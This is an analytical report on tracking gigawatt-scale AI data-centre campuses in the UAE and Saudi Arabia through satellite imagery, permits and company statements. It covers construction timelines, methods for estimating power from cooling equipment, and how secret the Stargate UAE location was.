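# Observing gigawatt-scale AI campuses in the Gulf by satellite and open sources

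## The Gulf campuses and who watches them

Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the planned capacity would sit on campuses, groups of data-centre buildings on one site that share power and cooling. The largest campuses would each need several gigawatts (GW) of electricity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is enough for a city the size of San Diego. The owners publish headline capacities and opening dates but few details, so outsiders use satellite images, permits, tenders and company statements to find out what has been built. If governments ever agree to limits on AI, each will also want to check what the others' data centres are doing, which might be easier with a handful of huge sites.

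### The sites in the UAE

The presidents of the United States and the UAE attended the unveiling of the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described 5 GW of data-centre capacity on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), with nuclear, solar and gas power. Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, gave a smaller area of 19.2 square kilometres. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, is building the campus, and American companies will help to operate it. The two governments reserved its computing for American hyperscalers (the largest data-centre operators, such as Microsoft and Google) and approved cloud providers. At full capacity the campus could consume the equivalent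 of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, which implies national demand of roughly 20 GW.

Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW of the campus, is a cluster, meaning a large group of chips on a shared network. It is part of Stargate, the programme through which OpenAI and its partners build AI infrastructure. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI named G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and said it expected 200 MW to go live in 2026. Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is constructing the buildings. Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, judges that G42 probably owns the chips and lists OpenAI as their user. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), put the cluster's cost at $30 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $37.9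 billion.

Plans for the other 4 GW are less settled. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras Systems and Qualcomm about joining the campus, as Semafor reported in *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Since the Iran war of 2026, the UAE has been revising the plan, and the later phases will probably go to several locations.

Khazna is also building a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate to the north-east. Epoch AI uses its progress to forecast the Abu Dhabi buildings, which Khazna started later. The design has 20 data halls of 5 MW each, according to S&P Global (2025). *Khazna expects to build more 100MW-scale data centres*, published by the Middle East business journal MEED, names Laing O'Rourke as the contractor and Etihad Water & Electricity as the power supplier, and gives a cost of about $272 million and a building time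 of 15 months. Per megawatt, that cost is a quarter to a third of the $8 million to $12 million that Khazna's chief executive gave as the company's average, so the two figures probably cover different amounts of work. *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, a listing by the market research firm Blackridge Research, names Microsoft as the main tenant, but this is weaker evidence than a statement from Khazna or Microsoft would be.

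### Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is pursuing its plans through Humain, a company that its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up in May 2025. Humain wants 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, as Hancock reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026). All the data centres in the kingdom totalled 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, so Humain would have to build about four times that in under five years to meet its 2030 target.

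The plans are spread over several sites and partners. At Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast, Humain and the developer DataVolt have started work on 100 MW of capacity, which they expect to be available in 2028. This is part of a 360 MW phase of a campus planned to reach 1.5 GW, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The capacity planned for 2028 has already been cut, since a deal of February 2025 called for DataVolt to have a 1.5 GW first phase operating by then. Nebius, a cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

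Humain has invited bids for a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) valued the contract at about $1 billion. Humain is also bringing in a contractor for a far larger campus while the design is still under way, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

Other announcements give details about the chips but few about the buildings. Humain plans up to 84 MW of new Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 chips, with deliveries from the last quarter of 2026 into 2027, according to EconoTimes in *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer will take 50 MW of it, The National reported in *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain's venture with the chipmaker AMD and with Cisco is further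 along, with AMD-based capacity already serving customers. The partners intend to add up to 250 MW from 2027 and reach up to 1 GW by 2030, according to Evertiq in *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

### What stands in early December 2026

Most of the announced capacity has not been built yet. The announced figure in the table is each site's full planned capacity, including any part already under construction.

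| Site or project | Announced | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1 GW | 200 MW | None confirmed |
| Rest of the UAE-US AI Campus | 4 GW | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Khazna, Ajman | 100 MW | 100 MW, due December 2026 | None confirmed |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1.5 GW | 100 MW, due 2028 | None |
| Humain, Riyadh tender | 100 MW, option for 200 MW | None | None |
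| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Up to 250 MW to follow from 2027 | Some, serving customers |

Nobody has shown publicly that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is running, and the promised date has slipped within 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala, told a conference that the phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, as Kamel reported. By June the expected date was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi this year* (2026). In late October G42 still expected a start in 2026 but had given no day or month, according to EconoTimes's *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

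Epoch AI updated its Stargate UAE database entry on 18 November 2026 and lists the site as under construction, with 0 MW in use. The line "Building 1 and 2 are operational" in the entry's timeline is a forecast for 1 December 2026, but a reader could easily mistake it for the current status. The newest high-resolution image in the entry dates from 16 November 2025, when the two buildings were partly complete and Epoch AI saw no clear sign of work on others.

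The forecast relies on the Ajman site, which Khazna first planned to open in the third quarter of 2025, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre* (2024). The opening date is now December 2026. Epoch AI judged that the Abu Dhabi buildings were three to six months behind Ajman in November 2025 but rising faster, and concluded that both sites could be ready together. That inference was fair at the time, but it depends on a single image more than a year old and on the latest date for a project that had already been delayed by over a year. There has also been a war since then. The 0 MW entry is not based on a recent high-resolution image either.

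According to news from November, OpenAI now has a local service in the UAE for inference, which means running a finished model for its users, and an Abu Dhabi government pilot relies on it. Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) that the chips are in data centres inside the country. They are not necessarily at Stargate UAE, since Khazna alone had 24 live data centres in the UAE by October 2024.

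Estimates of when the full 1 GW will be complete also vary. According to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), G42 expected in October 2025 to need another three years, which would mean late 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028. Its optimistic estimate is the third quarter of 2027, which assumes that eight more 100 MW buildings all start in December 2025 and take a year and a half each.

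### From megawatts to chips

A figure in megawatts can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment use. Facility power also includes the electricity that goes to cooling, power conversion and lighting. Epoch AI breaks facility power down into nested levels. The power used by AI chips (GPUs, or graphics processing units) is part of server power, which is part of IT power, which is part of facility power.

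The ratio between the two outer boxes, with everything at full load, is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

The ratio of facility power to IT power typically falls between 1.2 and 1.4. The 96 sites in the Epoch AI database have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. At that ratio, the first phase of Stargate UAE, with 200 MW of IT power, needs a supply of 260 MW. Its average draw would be lower, at 156 to 208 MW, because data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity after accounting for idle time and maintenance.

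Announcements often don't specify whether they mean IT power or facility power. The Commerce Department's phrase, "5GW of capacity for AI data centers", could mean either. If the 5 GW is IT power, the campus needs a supply of 6 to 7 GW. If it is facility power, only 3.6 to 4.2 GW reaches the servers. Epoch AI treats the 1 GW of Stargate UAE as IT power, and S&P Global also lists the capacity of the Ajman halls as IT power.

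For computing capacity the common unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's totals work out at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, counting arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. A newer chip counts as several H100s, so the unit measures capacity and is not a count of chips. Epoch AI's conversions for Stargate UAE are:

- 200 MW of IT power: 253,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,270 per megawatt
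- 1 GW of IT power: 2,021,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2,020 per megawatt

Power grows fivefold between the two lines, and computing grows eightfold. The later 800 MW would have to hold about 2,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which makes sense if the later buildings get newer and more efficient chips. An analyst who knows only the megawatts can therefore misjudge computing by a large factor, and also needs to know roughly when the operator installed the chips.

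Chip supply is a separate limit. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. That licence alone could not fill the first phase, because reaching 253,000 H100-equivalents would require each GB300 to match about seven H100s, which is more than it can do. A 2026 change in American export rules has since loosened this limit by letting G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, as Hancock reported.

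The chips do broadly two jobs: training, which produces or improves a model, and inference, which runs a model for its users. A large training run ties up many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The Commerce Department presented the campus as a place for American companies to serve the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 kilometres, which describes inference. But the same chips can do either job, and nothing in the published plans would stop an operator from training models there.

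### Observers and their images

Some states have their own satellites and can point them where they like. Arms-control treaties call these satellites and other state-run sensors national technical means. These states rarely publish what they find, and some have hostile reasons for looking. The Straits Times reported that Iran's armed forces issued a video in April 2026 threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people with knowledge of the project confirmed the location to Reuters. It is unclear whether Iran found it with a satellite or from public material.

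Everyone else buys images from commercial satellite companies and reads public records, a practice called open-source intelligence. The best-known example for AI is the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a free database that Epoch AI opened in November 2025 and described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's staff find candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier research. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they then study commercial images, permits and company disclosures, and use the results in models that estimate IT power, computing capacity and cost.

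Several public directories also list data centres, but their completeness and accuracy vary. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists therefore values satellite images as independent evidence. An image can confirm or contradict a listing copied from a press release. In the Gulf, the written record depends heavily on company statements and on trade journals that follow tenders, such as MEED.

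Both kinds of observer use three kinds of image. Optical images record reflected sunlight and look like ordinary photographs. Their value depends on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The best commercial satellites offer a resolution of 30 centimetres, at which a car is about 15 pixels long and an analyst can count machines on a roof. Optical cameras cannot capture the ground through clouds or in darkness.

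Thermal images record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, day and night, so they can help show whether equipment is giving off heat. They are much coarser than optical images. The thermal sensor on the US government's Landsat satellites has a resolution of about 100 metres, so a building 200 metres long spans about two pixels.

A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes. Radar works at night and through cloud. It is good at picking up new structures and changes in the ground between passes, but it does not measure heat.

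An observer has to establish four things about a campus, in order: where it is, how much computing it could hold, whether it is running, and what its chips are doing. Outsiders know Stargate UAE's location and planned capacity but have not publicly established whether it is running. The earlier steps are hard to skip because a warm roof is difficult to interpret without an estimate of how much equipment the building can cool, and asking whether chips are training a model is pointless until there is evidence that they are switched on.

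## Finding a campus and following its construction

### From a lead to a location

Outside analysts usually find a data centre by following a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or a construction tender, and then searching satellite images for the site, rather than by scanning images at random. Epoch AI, for example, learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times, and already had OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in an older database of chip clusters.

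In the Mississippi case, the lead named only Madison County. Epoch AI's staff looked over much of the county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in showed buildings that could be data centres, and a comparison with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana confirmed that they were. If a search of published images fails, the staff look for documents such as permits, which often give a more precise address. Epoch AI has also found sites by accident, including an Amazon site and a Microsoft site that it noticed while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio.

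Analysts search with free images first, mainly because high-resolution images are expensive. The Federation of American Scientists says they cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. If an analyst knows only that a campus is somewhere inside a square 50 kilometres on a side, images of all 2,500 square kilometres would cost at least $37,500. Once the analyst knows the location, an image of the full 26 square kilometres planned for the UAE-US AI Campus would cost $390 at the lowest price, or $7,800 at $300 per square kilometre.

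The usual free source is Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme that publishes frequent images with a resolution of 10 metres. Khazna's 100,000-square-metre site in Ajman covers about 1,000 pixels at that resolution, which is plenty to see cleared land or a new roof, but equipment is too small to make out. A large cooling fan 5.5 metres across is about half a pixel wide, compared with 11 pixels at a resolution of 50 centimetres. The Federation of American Scientists gives 50 centimetres as the resolution needed to identify a data centre's main features, and the small fans on an air-cooled chiller need 30 centimetres or better. To get images this sharp, an analyst buys an existing one or pays a satellite company to take a new one.

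American local governments often put permits online, and a permit for diesel generators can give their number and capacity before anyone installs them. Epoch AI warns that how much governments publish about permits varies greatly around the world. In the Gulf, contract news partly serves the same purpose. A report that Humain is building at Oxagon narrows the search to a single industrial city, which is a manageable area to watch. A tender for a data centre in Riyadh is a much weaker lead, and satellite images will show nothing until a contractor starts clearing land.

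A search without any lead may not work at all. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably identify even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings look too generic, and smaller ones can sit inside existing commercial premises. Epoch AI estimates that its own database covers 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity operating worldwide, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The database deliberately gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, which explains part of the gap. Even so, if it lists no other large data centre in a country, that is poor evidence that none exists.

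### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

A data hall is a big, low building with a flat and usually pale roof. So are many warehouses and factories. Epoch AI relies on three features that, in combination, set a modern AI data centre apart:

- **Outdoor cooling equipment.** AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, on the roof or along the walls. It appears as rectangular units with fans on top, and the fans sometimes look like dark holes.
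- **Backup generators.** These are mostly diesel units, visible as rows of narrow rectangles beside the data hall. They have no fans on top, which helps to distinguish them from chillers, but they may have exhaust stacks.
- **A substation.** In the United States this is typically an open grey yard with transformers, metal frames and cables.

The combination matters because each feature has other explanations. A factory may have chillers, and a substation next to a data hall may supply the neighbourhood. Trucks and loading bays around the edge of a building, with none of the three features, suggest a warehouse. The test can also miss real data centres, such as those built to Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious cooling fans outside. One such building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely.

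In the Gulf, the substation is the least reliable of the three. Operators in hot, dry countries may put the equipment indoors to control its temperature, so the analyst sees another plain rectangular building. Beside the Ajman site, for example, the local utility's power station is under a white roof. Overhead lines that end at such a building show that it is a substation, but the cables can also run underground.

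Construction is easier to spot in the desert. Few trees or crops hide earthworks, and straight boundaries, excavated soil and dark new roads stand out against bare ground. But these signs don't identify what is being built. The Ajman site is next to a large housing development, and in its first months the two would have been hard to tell apart without other information.

All three identifying features appear late in construction. For the first year or so, an analyst sees only a large building in roughly the right place and has to rely on the written lead to know what it is. Stargate UAE was still at that stage in its latest high-resolution image, and Epoch AI lists its cooling type as unknown.

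### The stages of construction

The Federation of American Scientists sets out eight stages for following a data centre's progress. The descriptions in the table are based on the Federation's study of Ajman where possible, and otherwise on what the work involves.

| Stage | What it looks like from above |
|---|---|
| Site clearing | A new perimeter, disturbed soil, access roads, storage units |
| Data hall planning | Outlines of the halls on prepared ground |
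| Foundation work | A dark base layer, then pale concrete slabs over it |
| Steel framing | Thin metal lines in a regular grid on top of the slabs |
| Roofing | A pale surface that spreads across the frame |
| Cladding | Walls around the frame, hard to see from directly overhead |
| Cooling and substations | Rows of units beside the halls or on the roofs, and electrical equipment |
| Commissioning | Very little change, apart from vehicles |

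Sentinel-2 images are detailed enough to show land clearing and roofs. Once cooling units are being installed, an analyst needs high-resolution images and can begin to estimate capacity from the number and type of units.

During foundation work, before the roof goes on, the floor layout may show where the rows of server racks will go, which gives a rough indication of how much the hall could hold. Images from this period are worth keeping because the roof will later hide the floor. They can't show which chips the operator will install, or how many. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made this objection to satellite monitoring in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists accepts the objection for indoor equipment but defends using images to check construction.

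The last two stages, testing and operation, are the hardest to tell apart because a finished hall looks the same from above in both. Large campuses also open in phases over months or years, so one building can be running while the next is still being excavated.

### Ajman: images against announcements

Khazna's Ajman data centre is the best-documented case in the Gulf. The Federation of American Scientists collected free images of the site from May 2024 to November 2025 and compared them with what the company had announced.

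| Date | Visible in the images | Announced by Khazna |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and white storage units | Nothing yet |
| 14 October 2024 | Outline of the perimeter and a dark line of disturbed ground | |
| 15 October 2024 | | Ground broken; 15 months to build; operational by the third quarter of 2025 |
| 16 November 2024 | The dark line is a road in its early stages | |
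| 3 April 2025 | Foundations incomplete, with bare ground in the east | |
| 21 April 2025 | | Steel structures complete; initial phase due in December 2026 |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over the dark base layer | |
| 22 August 2025 | Metal frame close to complete, with the eastern end still open | |
| 13 November 2025 | Roof well advanced | |

The first announcement was right about the start of work. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a clear perimeter. The opening date was much less believable, even at the time. Fifteen months from October 2024 is January 2026, which is after the announced opening in the third quarter of 2025. The dates are consistent only if the 15 months began between April and June 2024. The construction yards in the May image make that possible, but five months of work would then have produced little more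 than a boundary and the beginnings of a road.

The claim about the steel is more serious. The image of 3 April, taken 18 days before the announcement, shows parts of the building without foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that Khazna could not have finished the steel by the announcement. In later images, the slabs were still visible over much of the site five weeks after the announcement, and the frame was only nearing completion in late August, four months after Khazna had declared it complete. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", such as the supports for one part of the building, but the announcement would still have given readers the wrong idea of how far the work had got.

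Press coverage did not help catch this. DC Post MEA (2025) and MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* both carried the statement about the steel. Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* gives the original opening date. The UAE government's website published the October 2024 announcement as *Khazna Announces the UAE's First AI-Optimized Data Center* (Alnaqbi, 2025), under the name of Khazna's chief executive. These four items are not independent sources, because they all go back to two announcements by one company.

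The same April announcement moved the date for the initial phase to December 2026, at least 14 months later than first promised. In October 2025, S&P Global had expected the site to be operational by the second half of 2026. The new date is far more credible. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Counting from October 2024, this puts December 2026 well within the expected range of April 2026 to April 2027. An observer could have used the Sentinel-2 image and this rule of thumb to make a better forecast than Khazna's in October 2024.

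### Stargate UAE, observed and projected

The first announcement about Stargate UAE also came slightly before the visible work. On 15 May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce described the unveiling as "breaking ground" on a 1 GW data centre. A day later, *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) reported that the first phase had already broken ground. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 9 June, 25 days after the unveiling. The gap is small and "breaking ground" is a loose term, so calling the statement false would be unfair. But the June date is the better starting point for measuring how long construction takes.

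Epoch AI's entry for the site lists four dated steps. The start of clearing and the partly built halls of 16 November 2025 are observations, while the openings of the first 200 MW on 1 December 2026 and of the full 1 GW on 1 January 2028 are projections. The November image is the only high-resolution one, so the June date for the start of clearing probably comes from Sentinel-2. In October 2025, G42 released a time-lapse video taken from the ground. The Circuit's *UAE’s Stargate AI project takes shape in partnership with U.S* reported that the video showed huge concrete foundations and more than half a dozen cranes, and that 3,500 workers were on the site. Semafor published an official photograph the same week. Kamel reported from a talk by the head of Mubadala that by December there were more than 5,000 workers and contractors had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. That much concrete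 would cover two sites the size of Ajman's to a depth of half a metre, so the figure is at least plausible for two 100 MW buildings. The owners chose what to show, but their pictures show the same stage of work as the satellite image.

The projection for December 2026 depends on the Abu Dhabi buildings catching up with Ajman, and the Ajman images can be used to check whether they were rising fast enough. The images show disturbed ground at Ajman in mid-October 2024, about eight months before clearing began in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI judged that the gap had shrunk to between three and six months by mid-November 2025. If so, the Abu Dhabi buildings had reached in about five months a stage that took Ajman seven to ten, which means they were going up between 1.4 and 1.9 times as fast.

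At Ajman's pace from then on, the builders would have finished between March and June 2027. To finish by 1 December 2026, they needed to work 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as Ajman's builders. At the favourable end of Epoch AI's range they would finish early, and at the unfavourable end about a month late, in early January 2027. The projection was therefore reasonable when Epoch AI made it. The calculation assumes that the speed of the concrete and steel work carries over to cooling, wiring and testing, which are mostly out of sight, and that Ajman opens on time.

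The 2028 projection has weaker support. Its optimistic version assumes each later building will take a year and a half, "like the first two buildings", but nobody has yet shown that the first two are finished. The year and a half is the time from the start of clearing to the projected opening in December 2026, so if that opening is delayed, the 2028 projection should move back as well.

A new image could settle much of this by showing whether the cooling units are in place and whether work has begun on a third building, but suppliers have restricted images of the region since the war began. Planet Labs, an American satellite company, lengthened its delay on Middle East images in March 2026 (Arab News, *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, 2026). In April it announced that it would withhold images related to the conflict indefinitely (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre,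 *Planet Labs will indefinitely withhold satellite images*, 2026).

### How secret the location was

On 3 April 2026, Iran's armed forces released the video threatening Stargate UAE. It zooms in on Abu Dhabi in Google Maps and stops at what looks like empty desert, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026). It then switches to a view of the same area, tinted like night vision, in which the construction site is clearly visible. The caption ends with "though hidden by Google", according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. Five months later, Reuters described the location as "not publicly known" in its report for The Straits Times.

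Epoch AI had found the site well before the video. Its November 2025 newsletter announced that it had "located and analysed the Stargate UAE data center" (Epoch AI, 2025). The Frontier Data Centers Hub had opened earlier that month with 13 American sites, and the high-resolution image of Stargate UAE dates from 16 November, so Epoch AI probably found the campus around the middle of the month, more than four months before the video. It now publishes a satellite view that identifies the two buildings, although the entry gives the address only as Abu Dhabi. Commercial analysts may have found the site even earlier. Patel and colleagues, who sell data-centre forecasts, wrote in May 2025 that they tracked Gulf projects "building-by-building and quarter-by-quarter", but they did not say whether that included this site's position.

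Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* lists the campus and both buildings but marks the exact location as not public. The directory has also restricted addresses and coordinates in several Middle Eastern countries to paying clients because of the conflict. A missing map pin in 2026 can therefore reflect a safety decision and is weak evidence that a site's location is unknown.

Reuters was right if "publicly known" means that the owners had announced the location or that it was common knowledge. But Epoch AI found the site with commercial images and public information, so finding it did not require a spy satellite. Anyone who knew roughly where to look could probably have seen the cleared ground in free images from June 2025.

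The claim that Google had hidden the site is also doubtful. Free map services generally show archive pictures. Any picture of the area from before 9 June 2025 would show empty desert, so an image only ten months old could have produced the video's opening shot. Google had also published clear pictures of Khazna's Ajman site at several stages of construction, the latest from August 2025, which counts against a general policy of concealing Emirati data centres. This does not rule out a decision to keep an old picture of one sensitive place. Comparing the picture's date with those of the surrounding pictures would test for that, since if they are all equally old, the site's old picture needs no special explanation. Tom's Hardware repeated the word "hidden" but gave no evidence that Google had obscured anything.

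On its own, the video would be poor evidence of the location. Doctored satellite images have become far more common during the war, according to the German broadcaster DW, partly because AI tools make it easy to alter real pictures from Google Earth. A tinted image from a military that is making threats deserves particular suspicion. The two people who confirmed the location to Reuters did not confirm when the picture was taken or whether anyone had edited it, so the video is not reliable evidence of how far construction had progressed by April 2026.

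## Estimating power and computing capacity from cooling equipment

Satellite images show the machines outside a data hall that remove the servers' heat, but not the servers themselves. An analyst can use the number and size of these machines to estimate how much power the building can support, and then make a rougher estimate of its computing capacity.

### Why cooling limits computing

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Electrical resistance in the chips turns the energy they draw into heat, and the signals that leave through optical fibres carry away a negligible amount. Servers that draw 100 MW therefore give off 100 MW of heat, and power supplies and lighting add some more. In a liquid-cooled building, coolant carries heat from the server racks to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors, as Epoch AI explains.

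The capacity of the outdoor cooling equipment limits the power that the servers can use for long, because they soon have to slow down or shut off if the cooling can't keep up. Chillers are expensive, so owners have little reason to install far more than they need, although they normally add some spare units in case one fails. The cooling capacity is therefore usually a fair guide to the IT power the owner planned for, but not to how much the servers use on a given day.

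### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that features visible from above are good predictors of a unit's capacity. Its method has five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller has many small fans, while a cooling tower has a few large ones.
2. Count the units, and the fans on each unit. The chillers at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, for example, have 24 fans each.
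3. Measure the diameter of the fans and the floor space that each unit takes up.
4. Read the capacity of one unit from a regression, which is a line fitted to the product data. Chillers and cooling towers have separate regressions.
5. Convert the total cooling capacity into IT power and facility power.

The last step uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

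facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat that does not come from IT equipment, such as losses in power supplies. Epoch AI places total cooling capacity between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should be more than 1 and less than the peak PUE.

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at sites run by hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better information about the site. These values draw on several published figures, including an industry average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more and Google's average of 1.09 in 2025. Those two figures are averages over time, and peak PUE should be slightly higher because cooling takes more power on hot days.

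### Checking the model at Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the model with a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI reports a modelled cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. It compares this with a permit document that gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute.

The conversion to megawatts uses an industry unit, the cooling-tower ton. One ton is 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts, and the standard flow for each ton is 3 gallons per minute:

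- 144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 tons × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by only 0.6 per cent, but the permit figure is a water flow that has to be converted to heat. The standard conversion assumes that the water cools by about 5.6 °C in the tower. If it cooled by 8 °C, the same flow would carry away about 305 MW of heat.

The number of towers is also a problem. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environment department, gives 144,480 gallons per minute as the total for 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons per minute. One building with seven towers therefore handles half the flow, which corresponds to about 106 MW. The permit applicant, Westwood Solutions, represents Google in Omaha, according to Gonzalez's *Google Seeks To Stretch Farther In Northwest Omaha* (2023).

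Epoch AI's 210.5 MW figure probably covers both buildings, in which case the model did very well. It is much less likely that the model gave twice the correct capacity for one building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, lists 79 MW of IT power per building, which is compatible with 106 MW of cooling but not with 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* gives the same 79 MW average for the three buildings at a Google site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, where the third building also has seven towers. The mistake is probably in the description of the example rather than in the model.

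Even so, 106 MW is 1.34 times 79 MW, a higher ratio than a peak PUE of 1.2 would explain. The definition of a cooling-tower ton may account for the difference. A tower that serves a chiller also has to remove the heat from the chiller's compressor, so the unit includes 15,000 BTU for every 12,000 that come from the building. On that basis, towers rated at 106 MW can remove about 85 MW from the halls, only 7 per cent more than the IT power. An analyst who used the same overhead for chillers and towers could be wrong by a quarter even if they counted the equipment correctly.

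### How wrong the estimates can be

A cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model based on product data predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that an image can show how many fans there are but not how fast they turn.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had another reference, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. Epoch AI also expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

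The range of 77 to 118 per cent probably understates the model's error on new cases. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data, and a model usually fits the data used to tune it better than it fits new cases. The factor of 1.4 is a safer guide for a building in a new country, though one estimate in five still falls outside that range.

xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how wide an estimate can be. The site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which considered this consistent with the published capacity of 300 MW. It is consistent, but a range that wide would also have been consistent with a site half as large again. Here the published figure gives more information than the estimate does.

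Other evidence can narrow the range a great deal. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. A September 2026 statement by an Oracle executive supports an IT power of 103 MW per building. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the executive gave the capacity of six finished buildings as 618 MW. This matches an earlier figure from Crusoe, the site's developer. The two companies work on the same project, so their figures may have a common origin, but Oracle was describing capacity it had already delivered to its customer. Facility power of 147 MW and IT power of 103 MW imply a peak PUE of 1.43.

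Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a larger error than miscounting the units slightly. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin using its cooling-tower model. That was unrealistic for a building of that size, which led Epoch AI to discover that the equipment was air-cooled condensers. Both types can have large fans, but a cooling tower evaporates water and so removes much more heat for the same flow of air. The same mistake might have gone unnoticed if it had turned 60 MW into 150 MW at a large building.

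### A 100 MW building in the Gulf

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose an image of a finished Gulf building shows 60 air-cooled chillers, and the regression gives a capacity of 2 MW for each. The total cooling capacity is then 120 MW. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.2 gives an IT power of 100 MW, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a facility power of 140 MW.

The true IT power could differ from this in either direction:

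| Assumed error | True IT power if the model gives 100 MW |
|---|---|
| Model gives 77 to 118 per cent of the true value | 85 to 130 MW |
| Factor of 1.4, as in 80 per cent of estimates | 71 to 140 MW |
| Factor of 2, the extreme in the product data | 50 to 200 MW |

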